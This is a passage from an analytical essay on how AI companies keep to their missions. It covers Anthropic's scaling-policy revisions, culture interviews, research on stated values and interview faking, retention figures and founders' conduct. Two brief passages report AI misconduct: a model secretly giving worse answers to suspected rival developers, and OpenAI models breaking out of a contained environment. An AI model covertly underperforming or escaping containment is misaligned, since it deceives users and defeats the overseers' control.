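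| Theft of a model by a hostile state | Strong protection was a future requirement | Strong protection is a recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic would write a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | The threshold is higher, and the written case is a recommendation to the industry |
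| Safeguards for future models | Set out for two levels of ability ahead | Set out for the next level only |
| Existing ASL-3 protections | In force | Still in force, whatever competitors do |

The main reason Anthropic gives in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic said it could have defined the later safety levels loosely enough to pass them easily, but that doing so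 would have betrayed the policy's intent.

Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on what it had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the 2024 version widened the exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", although it had always been able to revise the policy. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay from June 2026, cites a longtime critic who says that Anthropic employees described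 the policy to him in those terms more than a dozen times. Staff and outsiders had relied on the headline commitment, although the footnote let Anthropic depart from it, and Williams and Freund fault the company for failing to correct the impression.

Williams and Freund were at first "rather negative" about version 3 but came to favor it. They argue that a company that expects to break a promise is better off withdrawing it openly, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still saw a loss, because deploying a model in breach of the old commitment would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Reporting that the risk is unacceptable and deploying anyway would not provoke the same reaction. They also thought that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

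*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* offers a harsher explanation, that each loosening came at a higher valuation, from about $4 billion in 2023 to $380 billion in February 2026. That proves little, because the valuation was rising throughout, so any series of revisions would have shown the same pattern. A better objection is that the old commitment mattered most under competitive pressure, which Anthropic now gives as its reason for dropping it. A promise to hold back only when rivals are equally careful, or far behind, gives no protection against that pressure.

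Anthropic did add some things that outsiders can check. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades itself on them, and in April 2026 it announced that it had met two. A revision the same month gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

Later changes weakened some commitments and added others. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to share complete Risk Reports with its "regular-clearance" staff. By version 3.4, dated July 2026, it guaranteed the complete text to "at least 200" employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, so fewer than one in 25 could end up with access to the complete text. Anthropic also added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy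 does not cover, though it could keep that promise without pausing.

Anyone can find these changes because Anthropic keeps the old versions online and publishes a log of revisions. That is an advantage over OpenAI's mission statement, whose history a blogger had to piece together from tax returns. The chief executive and the official responsible for Anthropic's policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The log shows that a promise has changed, but it doesn't stop the company from changing a promise just before it would apply.

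### What the research on stated values found

Two large studies suggest that published values, taken as a whole, predict very little. For *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2015), Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales collected the values that S&P 500 companies advertised on their websites. They found that 85% of the companies had a section on their values. Innovation was the most common value, at 80%, followed by integrity and respect, at 70%. They found no relation between the advertised values and how well the companies performed.

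They then used surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, which asks employees whether managers' actions match their words and whether managers are honest and ethical in business. Companies that scored well on these questions tended to be more productive and profitable and to attract applicants more easily. Publicly traded companies scored lower than private ones, which is a concern for any company that hopes to keep to its mission after going public.

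In *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?*, Donald Sull, Stefano Turconi and Charles Sull (2020) directly compared official values with employees' opinions. They looked at nearly 700 large companies, more than 80% of which published their values. Integrity was again among the most common, at 65%. They used software to measure how favourably employees wrote about each of nine common values in over a million Glassdoor reviews. If official values described the real culture, employees should have praised collaboration more at companies that listed it. The correlations were weak for all nine values and slightly negative for four, including collaboration.

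Writing values down can be useful even if stated values don't predict how companies behave. When most companies claim integrity, the claim can't distinguish the honest ones from the others, so it is unlikely to predict anything. Some companies may also adopt a value because they are bad at it. If adding "collaboration" to the list helps a company's departments work together better, but they still do so worse than those at most companies, the company will look hypocritical in a comparison even though the text helped.

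The results about integrity have similar problems. Employees may think better of their managers because the company is doing well. Listed companies are often larger and older than private ones, and either difference could affect what employees think of managers. The companies in the Great Place to Work surveys had also volunteered for them, and people who post on Glassdoor are not a random sample of staff. Above all, neither study separated vague values from checkable ones. Both are good evidence that an investor or regulator should ignore a list of virtues, but they provide almost no evidence about a promise like the one in OpenAI's Charter.

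### When the document replaces the conduct

A more serious charge is that a values document can do harm. Leaders who have written one may start to treat it as a description of the company and stop checking whether it is accurate. Suppose a company lists "we welcome criticism", and a junior researcher reports that her manager mocked her for questioning a test result. If the leaders believe their own list, they'll assume that she misunderstood, and she is worse off than at a company with no list. An anonymous feedback form can do the same harm when leaders point to it as proof that they listen, whether or not it changes anything. The people who wrote the document are also the least likely to notice when the company doesn't live up to it, because nobody mocks them for asking questions.

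A company can reduce this danger by treating the document as a set of predictions and testing them. If it claims to welcome criticism, it can count how many objections staff raised last quarter and how many changed a decision, and check whether the people who raised them still work there.

Even a poor text can give staff something to cite, though. Schmidt changed his mind about "Don't be evil" during a debate over an advertising product. An engineer said that the product was evil, and Schmidt compared the effect to a bomb going off in the room. Everyone stopped, argued about the ethics, and eventually dropped the product. Schmidt is not a neutral witness to Google's ethics, and one meeting is thin evidence, but the story shows how such a phrase can work. Because the founders had already endorsed those words, the engineer's superiors had to answer his objection, and he did not have to prove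 that the product would lose money or break a law.

A published text can do the same for outsiders. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model with a 319-page document about its safety. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the document disclosed that the model would secretly give worse answers if it judged that someone was using it to develop a rival frontier system. Researchers found the passage within hours and protested, which they could do only because Anthropic had written the practice down. About a day later Anthropic made the restriction visible to users and apologised for the trade-off, but kept the restriction.

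The charge applies to vague values, and the reply applies to specific commitments. Leaders can most easily hide behind a value that no fact could contradict. The more precisely a company says what it will do, the harder it is to confuse the statement with actually doing it.

### Rewriting a weak value

Suppose an AI company's website has this sentence:

> We put safety first and release our models responsibly.

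The company could replace it with something like this:

> We do not release a model until our safety team has completed every test on our published list, even if a competitor releases first. Only the head of the safety team can make an exception. She must explain it in writing to the board and all staff, and we publish the explanation on the day of release. With every release, we publish the date each test ended. We announce any change to this rule or the list of tests at least 90 days before it takes effect.

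Everyone now knows that the launch date moves if testing isn't finished, and who decides on exceptions. A journalist can compare the date of the last test with the date of the release. A company that wanted to cheat would have to publish a date that several of its employees would know was false, which is much riskier than stretching the meaning of "responsibly".

Under this rule, the company could still fill its list with easy tests, and outsiders would need some expertise to notice. The rule will also sometimes delay a harmless model, as any simple rule will. The 90 days are there because a standard in Anthropic's policy became narrower in the month it came into force. A company in a fast-moving field might prefer 30 days, but the exact number matters less than choosing it before anyone knows which launch it will delay.

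## Hiring people who believe in the mission

Even a rule that anyone can check needs people inside the company who will object when managers break it. A company can try to win over its current staff, or it can hire people who already care about the mission. Anthropic uses a separate interview to find such people, which candidates, journalists and coaching firms have described in some detail.

### Anthropic's culture interview

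Daniela Amodei led recruiting at OpenAI and at the payments company Stripe before she co-founded Anthropic, and she introduced its culture interview at the start. In Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup’s Culture in Hypergrowth* (2024), she warns that interviewers without set criteria may simply hire people they like, who are often similar to themselves. She recommends that a company decide which qualities it values, work out how to assess them, and "be as objective about that as possible".

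Candidates for every kind of job at Anthropic take a culture interview, even back-office and policy recruits, according to the Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). The culture interview is one of up to five rounds of interviews and tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*. Candidates may use Claude to prepare, but not during a live interview unless Anthropic explicitly allows it. The culture interview lasts about 45 minutes, according to Pelaez's *Anthropic Culture Interview (questions and prep)*, a coaching firm's guide.

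Axios' *Scoop* reports that an employee conducts the culture interview after being nominated, but doesn't say who nominates him. He can come from any department, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), a Chinese business-news article, so a salesperson could presumably interview a researcher. Nick Lewis, who heads recruiting for Anthropic's sales and marketing side, says in SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) that interviewers of all kinds need at least 30 days at the company and must complete several stages of training on its culture and values. After only 30 days, an interviewer may have learned to describe the culture without having seen it under pressure, though Anthropic may require more of its culture interviewers.

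The interviewer works from suggested questions, not a full script. Exponent's *Anthropic Culture Guide*, another coaching product, lists questions that candidates remember, including whether they have ever had a moral conflict with their work, whether they have gone out of their way to uphold a principle, and what concerns they have about Anthropic's direction. The interviewer may spend several minutes on one answer. If a candidate says that she once objected to a project, he might ask whom she told, what she lost by it and what she would do differently now. Candidates told Bloomberg that the interview felt more like therapy. According to Huxiu, well-argued criticism of Anthropic helps a candidate a lot, while someone who can talk only about everyday product risks will struggle to pass.

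One candidate told Axios they were asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up building AI for the sake of safety and its stock fell to zero as a result. Others remember a milder version, about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. A writer on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, answered honestly that they would not be happy, and thought the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer".

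The culture interviewer can veto a candidate who has passed everything else, according to a second-hand report in Huxiu. This fits with Lewis's statement that Anthropic is comfortable turning away even top-tier people who don't share its mission. Anthropic gives rejected candidates no feedback and normally lets them apply again after 12 months, according to its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*.

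Accounts conflict on when interviewers began to ask about the stock. Two former employees told Axios that the question was not part of the interview in the past, but posts on Blind indicate that candidates were asked it in 2025. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, wrote in August 2026, with a share sale approaching, that the company was "now asking" it. Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic had a culture interview "since day one", but she was talking about the interview as a whole, not this question. Most likely, the question was added later, by 2025 at the latest, and some interviewers began asking it before others.

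The question is a weak test of honesty because any candidate can guess which answer Anthropic prefers. It may work better as a warning. Candidates learn from it that the company is at least talking about a decision that would make their shares worthless, which gives those who mainly want money a reason to go elsewhere. Those who join anyway can't easily complain later that nobody told them. Asking the question also commits managers a little, since thousands of employees may remember it when an expensive safety decision comes up.

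### OpenAI and a much smaller company

OpenAI's public guide for candidates lists alignment with the company's mission and values among the qualities OpenAI looks for, alongside collaboration and openness to feedback. The guide describes a skills assessment followed by several hours of final interviews, but it does not describe a separate interview about mission and values.

OpenAI once relied more on what happened after hiring. The journalist Karen Hao, who spent time at the company for MIT Technology Review, reported in 2020 that its career ladder included the Charter. Junior staff had to understand and internalise it, and the most senior had to hold colleagues accountable for upholding it. A manager who has watched someone work for a year has much better evidence than an interviewer has after 45 minutes. But the managers making these judgements may themselves have drifted from the mission.

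Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. That September, when the company had about ten employees, another co-founder, Daniel Gross, told Reuters that it spent hours checking whether candidates had "good character", and that he liked to find people who were interested in the work rather than the hype around it. In a company that small, the founders can meet every candidate themselves. Less than a year later, Gross left for Meta, one of the largest companies in the AI race. He may have had good reasons, but if a founder can leave that quickly, careful vetting probably can't predict what an ordinary recruit will do.

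Anthropic's hiring process is better documented than OpenAI's, partly because so many people want to get through it. The evidence isn't enough to conclude that Anthropic's staff are more committed.

### Who applies, who gets in and who leaves

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider described three ways a company ends up with people who think alike in *The People Make the Place* (1987), now known as the attraction–selection–attrition model. People apply to organisations whose goals and character appeal to them (attraction). The organisation picks those who seem to fit, for example through interviews (selection). Those who turn out not to fit tend to leave (attrition). Schneider thought that the founder's goals started this process, and that over time the people who remain come to define the organisation.

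In 1998 he and three colleagues tested one prediction of the model by comparing the personality scores of about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations. Managers in the same organisation resembled one another more than chance would explain. This supports the model's prediction but does not show what causes the resemblance, which could also appear if people changed to suit their employer after they arrived.

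Anthropic's early employees probably believed in its mission in large part because the company attracted people who already did. A new company with seven founders who had left OpenAI over safety would mostly have appealed to people who worried about safety, and Nolan reports that many early employees also came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Dario Amodei wrote in late 2026 that many recruits had joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that he has often seen rivals take a closer look at Anthropic's policies as a result. This is good for the industry if it works, but once every company has adopted a practice, it no longer draws conscientious people to Anthropic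 in particular.

He has also tried to put some people off. Before the stock-market listing, he described the kinds of people he would not hire and said he preferred people with low egos who work well in teams and care about the public benefit, as reported in Gazete Oksijen's *Anthropic CEO'su işe almayacağı 4 insan tipini sıraladı* (2026). Such a speech takes little effort and may discourage a few honest opportunists, but those willing to pretend can learn from it which traits to fake.

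The kind of people a company attracts also changes as it succeeds, even if no one intends it. In 2021, an applicant who cared only about money had financially safer options. By the day of the listing, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, which must attract many people who never think about safety. They may be excellent engineers, and some will come to care about it. But interviewers now have to screen for commitment to the mission, which applicants once did themselves by choosing whether to apply.

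### How much an interview can reveal

Psychologists have studied job interviews for a century, mostly by comparing interviewers' scores of candidates with supervisors' later ratings of their work. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Paul Sackett and colleagues pooled a large body of this research. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a common scale, had an average correlation of 0.42 with job performance, the highest of any method they examined. (Zero would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one.) Unstructured interviews averaged 0.19.

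Good evidence therefore supports Daniela Amodei's advice to replace "vibes" with criteria. But even a correlation of 0.42 means that differences in interview scores account for only about 18% of the differences in performance. Anthropic's interview is also only partly structured, since interviewers choose and reword their questions. And a supervisor's rating of how well someone does her job doesn't measure whether she would tell her manager on the evening before a launch that a test result looks wrong. Speaking up like this may well lower her rating.

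Candidates can also fake. In *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview* (2007), Julia Levashina and Michael Campion found that over 90% of the undergraduate job candidates they surveyed had faked to some degree. Most of the faking was fairly mild, such as exaggerating or leaving things out. The share who admitted to something closer to lying ranged from 28% to 75%, depending on the kind of lie. Questions about what people had done produced less faking than questions about what they would do in an imaginary situation. By that standard, asking candidates about a real moral conflict is better than asking them to imagine a stock price of zero.

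Levashina and Campion also found that follow-up questions increased faking, possibly because the questions showed candidates what the interviewer wanted to hear. Anthropic's interviewers rely on long follow-ups to get past rehearsed answers, so this result should worry them. The participants were students in mock interviews, though, and an experienced interviewer who asks for checkable details may do better. But in *Honest and Deceptive Impression Management in the Employment Interview* (2015), Nicolas Roulin, Adrian Bangerter and Levashina found that interviewers were generally poor at telling when candidates were faking, and that experience did not help much.

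Some applicants to Anthropic now hire private coaches, spending $4,600 on average, Bloomberg reported. Aline Lerner, who runs a coaching company, pointed out that a few thousand dollars is a sensible price for a salary $200,000 higher. Pelaez's guide gives a good idea of what coaches teach. It advises candidates to avoid sounding scripted, because memorised stories can backfire. It tells them to disagree with some part of the company's approach, because agreeing with everything looks uncritical, and to describe a dilemma that made them truly uncomfortable, because appearing "too perfect" can be a red flag. The guide also urges candidates to be honest and offers a five-part framework for their answers.

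Anthropic looks for doubt and discomfort in candidates because they are harder to fake than enthusiasm, but once enough candidates know that, a coach can help them rehearse both. Keeping the questions secret won't help for long when thousands of people have heard them.

Coaching can also do some good. Todd Maurer, Jerry Solamon and Michael Lippstreu studied promotion interviews in *How Does Coaching Interviewees Affect the Validity of a Structured Interview?* (2008) and found that the interviews predicted performance better among coached candidates. A nervous candidate who really did stand up to her last employer may need help to explain it clearly. But the candidates in the study were trying to show skills they needed for the job, whereas a candidate coached in sincerity is trying to show a motive, which nobody can ask her to demonstrate on the spot.

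A company learns more about whether candidates are sincere when it asks for something that insincere ones would be less willing to give. Ivan Vendrov took a junior job at Anthropic in late 2022 and has since left. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026), he recalls that a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as the co-founders had. He said yes, though he couldn't tell whether the job offer depended on it. Such a pledge should deter people who come for the money, if they expect to have to keep it. It also deters people who believe in the mission but need the money to support their children.

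### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows why the mix of applicants matters as much as the quality of the interview. The inputs are invented, because no company has published real ones.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply, 400 of them mission-motivated, and that the interview passes 80% of the motivated applicants and 30% of the others. Then 320 motivated applicants and 180 others pass. The interview raises the share of motivated people from 40% to 64%, but more than a third of those who pass are still not motivated by the mission.

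Now suppose the others pay for coaching, which raises their pass rate to 60%. Or suppose nobody gets coaching, but the company's wealth attracts so many new people that only 20% of applicants are motivated. The table shows the effect of each change alone and of both together.

| Situation | Motivated applicants who pass | Others who pass | Motivated share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 320 of 400 | 180 of 600 | 64% |
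| Coaching for the others | 320 of 400 | 360 of 600 | 47% |
| Wealth attracts more of the others | 160 of 200 | 240 of 800 | 40% |
| Both | 160 of 200 | 480 of 800 | 25% |

In the third row, the interviewers ask the same questions and judge the answers as well as they did at the start, but now most of the people they pass are not motivated by the mission.

Coaching and wealth both lower the motivated share, but the company might not notice. At the start it passes half of all applicants. With coaching it passes 68%, and its recruiters might tell the board that candidates are getting better. When wealth changes the mix of applicants, it passes only 40%, and the recruiters might say that they have raised their standards.

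For 64% of those who pass to be motivated again after wealth has changed the mix of applicants, the interview would have to pass only about 11% of the others instead of 30%. In theory, a second interview of the same quality would achieve this. If applicants had to pass both, 128 of the 200 motivated ones and 72 of the 800 others would get through, which is 64% again. But this works only if the two interviews make unrelated mistakes, and a good actor who fools one interviewer will probably fool the next. Even if it worked, the company would turn away 72 of the 200 people it most wanted.

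In the example, a candidate either has the motivation or lacks it, and technical skill plays no part. Real candidates care about several things, and many would give up some money for the mission but not all of it. This makes the interviewer's job harder, because he must judge how much a candidate cares about the mission, not only whether she does.

### What the retention figures measure

Supporters of Anthropic's hiring often cite its retention rate, usually SignalFire's figure of 80%, which SignalFire called the highest among the AI laboratories. SignalFire also reported that 88% of people offered technical jobs accepted them, as did 95% of those offered jobs in sales and marketing.

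SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that studies the market for technical workers, wrote the article with Lewis, who recruits for Anthropic. The article doesn't state the period or method behind Anthropic's 80% retention figure, though Huxiu describes it as retention over two years. SignalFire's wider report on the technology workforce that year put Google DeepMind at 78%, OpenAI at 67% and Meta at 64%. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is notable, but DeepMind came within two points of Anthropic as a subsidiary of a conventional listed company, so a high figure evidently doesn't require a famous culture interview.

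SignalFire's 80% two-year retention figure, published in July 2025, can only cover people who had joined Anthropic by the middle of 2023, when the company was a small fraction of its present size. Most of today's staff arrived later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports the investor Paul Kedrosky's November 2026 estimate that the median employee had been there for roughly nine months. This is consistent with SignalFire's figure, because a company that doubled its staff in nine months would have a median tenure of nine months even if nobody left. But it means the 80% is almost no evidence of how the typical current employee will behave.

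Even a perfect retention figure would measure only whether people stay, and they stay for many reasons. These include shares that vest over time and keep rising in value, good colleagues and interesting work, none of which requires any interest in the mission. Moneycontrol's *Anthropic News* (2026) reports Dario Amodei as saying that two people who left came back within two weeks and apologised, but it is unclear whether they missed the mission or the job.

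Commitment to the mission can also make people leave. Anthropic's founders lowered OpenAI's retention rate when they left over safety. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns, counts in the statistics the same as someone who left for a higher salary. If a company drifted from its mission and all its believers resigned, its retention would fall for a year or so and then perhaps recover to an excellent level, because everyone who stayed would be comfortable with the drift. An outsider would learn more from knowing why people left, and whether a disproportionate share came from the safety teams, than from the retention rate.

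### Two lenders in Bolivia

In *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (2010), Julie Battilana and Silvia Dorado compared two companies that hired differently for the same kind of mission. BancoSol and Caja Los Andes both grew out of Bolivian charities in the 1990s and made small loans to poor people on a commercial basis. Their loan officers had to care about borrowers and still get the money back. Otherwise they might stop lending to the poor or keep lending to people who could not repay.

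BancoSol hired experienced people, some from banking and some from social work and similar fields, and hoped that a common commitment to the mission would unite them. But the two groups fell into a conflict they could not resolve, and the bank's performance suffered.

Los Andes mostly hired young graduates with little or no work experience, who had not yet absorbed the habits of either profession. Unlike BancoSol, which talked about the purpose of the work, Los Andes concentrated on the method. It trained its staff intensively in its own way of lending and rewarded them for doing it well. They came to identify with being good at the job, and the company avoided the conflict and grew steadily.

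The comparison suggests that hiring believers is not the main thing. BancoSol's former social workers presumably believed in helping the poor as sincerely as anyone. A frontier AI company does something similar to BancoSol when it hires safety researchers for their concern about catastrophe and salespeople for their record in selling software. Asking both groups the same questions about the mission may not be enough to make them agree about a launch date. The company might also need to train all of them in one way of working, for instance by having every new engineer help run a safety evaluation before shipping a product.

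A comparison of two companies in one country can't prove much, and Los Andes differed in other ways, such as having foreign consultants help design its methods. Lending is also easier to turn into a routine than AI research. A loan officer can learn in a few months how to judge whether a market trader will repay, but nobody has a reliable procedure for deciding whether a new kind of model is safe. And people who learned a job entirely from their employer have little to compare its methods with. If Los Andes had gradually started turning away its poorest borrowers, an experienced social worker might have noticed sooner than a young graduate who had only worked there.

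### Insularity and frank disagreement

Critics think Anthropic's hiring creates a staff who agree with one another and defer to their leaders. The Washington Post, as quoted by Slashdot, reported that an Anthropic hiring manager texted an unsuccessful candidate that the culture interview was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". The manager was probably joking. More seriously, the newspaper claims, based on interviews with more than a dozen people, that staff treat certain beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably surpass humans. A former employee described a widespread feeling that it was fine for Anthropic to accumulate power because the company would use it responsibly.

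Schneider's model would predict this, and he saw the danger himself. People who are alike cooperate easily while a company is young, but they are likely to overlook the same things when circumstances change. Van den Steen's work on shared beliefs raises a similar concern.

Shared belief in the mission can make disagreement easier, because people argue more openly when they trust one another's motives. Suppose a researcher tells a product manager that his launch plan is reckless. He will defend himself if he thinks she is protecting her own department, but he is more likely to ask what she has seen if he is sure they want the same outcome. Fortune reported that Dario Amodei made a related point on a podcast, saying he can be completely candid with his employees about the company's direction and its problems. Interviews that reward well-argued criticism of the company should also bring in some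 people who are good at it.

Vendrov's memoir contains evidence for both sides. He found the leaders "very responsive to criticism". He also doubted that the company's approach to alignment would work on more capable systems, but he couldn't win any of the arguments and decided to suppress his doubts. At lunch one day, someone remarked that they were all there because they worried about existential risk. A colleague answered that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, they changed the subject. Vendrov wrote from memory years later, about a few months in a junior role, and he chose the emotionally intense moments, so his account can't establish what the company was like for most people.

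Still, it suggests how both sides could be right. Shared aims make it easier to disagree about means, such as whether a particular test is good enough, but they may make it harder to question the assumptions that brought everyone there, such as the idea that a careful company should be building these systems at all. Someone who rejects that idea will rarely apply, and if she does, she may impress the interviewer with her reasons and then decline the job. So a company's employees can argue vigorously even if hardly any of them would argue that it should stop building these systems.

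Frankness about how to pursue the mission probably does more than variety of opinion to prevent everyday drift, which usually happens through many small decisions about tests and dates. Such frankness helps much less when the leaders' whole strategy is mistaken. For some protection against such a mistake, a company could choose a few of its culture interviewers from employees who have openly opposed a major decision and stayed. They would be more likely to recognise a useful dissenter, and candidates would learn that such people can do well there. The company could also keep every interviewer's scores and check two or three years later whether the hires who scored highest had raised more objections than the rest. Anthropic, which has hired thousands of people this way, must have enough data to try this.

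## The founders' example, and passing it on as the company grows

Even carefully chosen recruits arrive without knowing which of a company's stated values its managers take seriously. They find out by watching, and in a young company they mostly watch the founders. Suppose a founder says at every meeting that safety comes first, and then has to choose between promoting a manager who skipped a test to launch on time and one who finished the test and launched late. Her staff will remember that choice longer than anything she said at the meetings.

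### What founders reward, give up and explain

Staff can also judge a founder's sincerity by what she gives up, but only if an insincere founder would have kept it. Imagine a founder who cares only about money and would gain $10 million if her staff thought she cared about the mission, because they would work harder for less pay. She would give up $1 million to convince them, so a sacrifice of that size doesn't show that a founder is sincere. She would not give up $20 million, so staff who see a founder do that can conclude that she probably cares about the mission. But their belief in her becomes more valuable as the company grows. Once that belief is worth $1 billion, even an insincere founder could give up $20 million and still profit.

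Vendrov remembers a cheap example from his first months at Anthropic, when about forty people worked in its office. One evening the company surprised them with a sushi chef. The next day a co-founder wrote on Slack, the company's internal chat, that the dinner set the wrong tone and that he would rather serve rice and beans. The message cost him nothing, so it proved little about his motives, but it told the whole office within a day what a founder disapproved of. (The kitchen also stocked what Vendrov considered the best croissants in the country, so the rule evidently had exceptions.)

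Vendrov probably learned more from how his manager set priorities. He had expected to help plan how the company would put AI to beneficial use, but found that others had already made most of the decisions and that the company was automating customer support to fund its research. When he complained that he wasn't working on projects he believed in, his manager suggested he work longer hours so that he could do both. A new employee would learn from that reply that the company considered those projects optional. It was only one conversation, though, and managers at many companies would have said the same.

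Explaining a decision takes a founder very little time, and the explanation can influence decisions she will never see. If she delays a launch and gives no reason, some staff will assume that the safety team was worried and others that the advertising wasn't ready. If she writes that she delayed it because nobody could explain a test result, a manager who gets an unexplained result next year will know what to do. This is how employees learn the kind of principle Kreps had in mind, one they can apply to cases nobody foresaw.

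### Dario Amodei's talks and memos

Dario Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure Anthropic's culture is good (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture*). The company had about 2,500 employees by then. According to Business Chief's *Dario Amodei*, he found it harder to work directly on training models and building products, and thought he could have more effect by making the company a good place to work.

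If he works 50 hours a week, 40% is 20 hours. In an office of forty people, that would be half an hour a week for each of them. With 5,000 employees, it is about 14 seconds each, so he has to address them all at once.

Every two weeks Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, talks to the company for an hour about product strategy, geopolitics and the AI industry, working from a document of three or four pages. A large fraction of the staff attend, in person or by video. They call the talk a "Dario Vision Quest", a name he resisted at first because it sounded psychedelic. He takes questions during the talk and answers more on Slack between talks. He wants a reputation for "telling the company the truth about what's happening", without the defensive "corpo speak" that he thinks is often necessary in public.

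The Washington Post, as quoted by Slashdot, however, reports that the same talks, along with Amodei's essays and long memos, have established a set of beliefs that staff treat as obvious and righteous. These include the beliefs that AI will inevitably surpass humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious. The newspaper reports that the core of the culture is a belief that Anthropic and Amodei know what is best for the world.

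Both accounts may be accurate, since a frank, well-informed and persuasive leader will tend to win his staff over to his opinions. For the mission, it matters whether those opinions are commitments or forecasts. Staff can hold him to a commitment such as "We delay a launch if we can't explain a test result." A forecast such as "AI that surpasses humans is inevitable" gives them nothing to hold him to, even if the company discusses such forecasts every two weeks for years. It also makes not building such AI seem pointless before anyone has discussed that option.

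On the day of the stock-market listing, Amodei also committed Anthropic to pacing the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". This commitment is stronger than the company's written policy, which since February 2026 has contained no general commitment to pause. An employee who heard him could reasonably expect Anthropic to stop if it lacked that confidence, rather than only consider stopping, as the policy would lead them to expect.

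Some evidence suggests that he means what he says about the danger. In a 2022 memo, which became public through court records, he told staff that he saw a 20 to 30% chance of AGI destroying humanity or permanently stunting it. He has also put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a profile in The Information, a technology news site. The profile reports that while he was still at OpenAI, his safety team's worries about a planned model, GPT-3, delayed a $1 billion investment from Microsoft by several months. He didn't own OpenAI, but the delay must have made him unpopular.

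The profile also describes a closed meeting in 2026 at which a director suggested improving AI's image by advertising benefits such as new drugs. Amodei immediately refused, because he thought the question this time was closer to whether humanity would survive. Anthropic later ran a television advertisement during the World Cup that opened with gloomy scenes, including a row of gravestones. Staff would have learned from this that their chief executive wouldn't play down the danger to please the public. But it isn't clear that he gave anything up, since a company that markets itself as the careful one may gain when people are frightened.

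Quiroz-Gutierrez compares Amodei's style to that of Ray Dalio, the founder of the investment firm Bridgewater, who encourages employees to criticise even its senior people. Some critics think such bluntness makes employees more guarded. The comparison fits only partly, because most accounts of Anthropic describe a founder being frank with his staff, and the mission depends at least as much on whether they are frank with him. Vendrov found the leaders responsive to criticism when the company was small. Some investors now complain, according to 凤凰网, that Amodei doesn't listen even to experienced people in the technology industry. They may only mean that he rejected their advice, which a founder protecting a mission will sometimes have to do. Anthropic could answer the question better than journalists could, by counting how often a question at one of the talks changed a decision.

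### A contrast at OpenAI

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, gave an interview in July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained environment in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Shontell (2026), *What it's like to be a founder of the most high-stakes startup*, he was asked what surprised him most and how to prevent another breach, and he said the incident mattered less than the models' general level of ability. It stood out to him that the defenders hadn't been able to use OpenAI's model, and he wanted to make such models more accessible. He also said that people don't understand the company's "extreme focus on AI safety".

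Jan Leike gave a different account when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, saying that his safety team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. An employee who hears a founder speak of an extreme focus on safety, but sees the safety team short of computing power, will believe what they see. The two statements are two years apart, however, and OpenAI may have changed. Brockman offered better evidence when he mentioned a model that OpenAI had taken down before adding safeguards, because a company has to give something up to take a model down.

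It would be unfair to conclude from this that Amodei is franker than Brockman, because Brockman was talking to a journalist during an investigation, and Amodei himself thinks that leaders often have to be defensive in public. The useful contrast is between what an OpenAI founder said about safety and what an OpenAI safety leader said he had to work with.

### How quickly newcomers outnumber everyone else

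A founder's example works best on people who were there to see it. The share of a company's staff who were not there is

share of newcomers = 1 − (original staff who remain ÷ present staff)

If a company grows from 2,500 people to 5,000 and nobody leaves, half of its staff are new. If 10% of the original staff leave during that growth, 2,250 of them remain, and 55% of the 5,000 are new.

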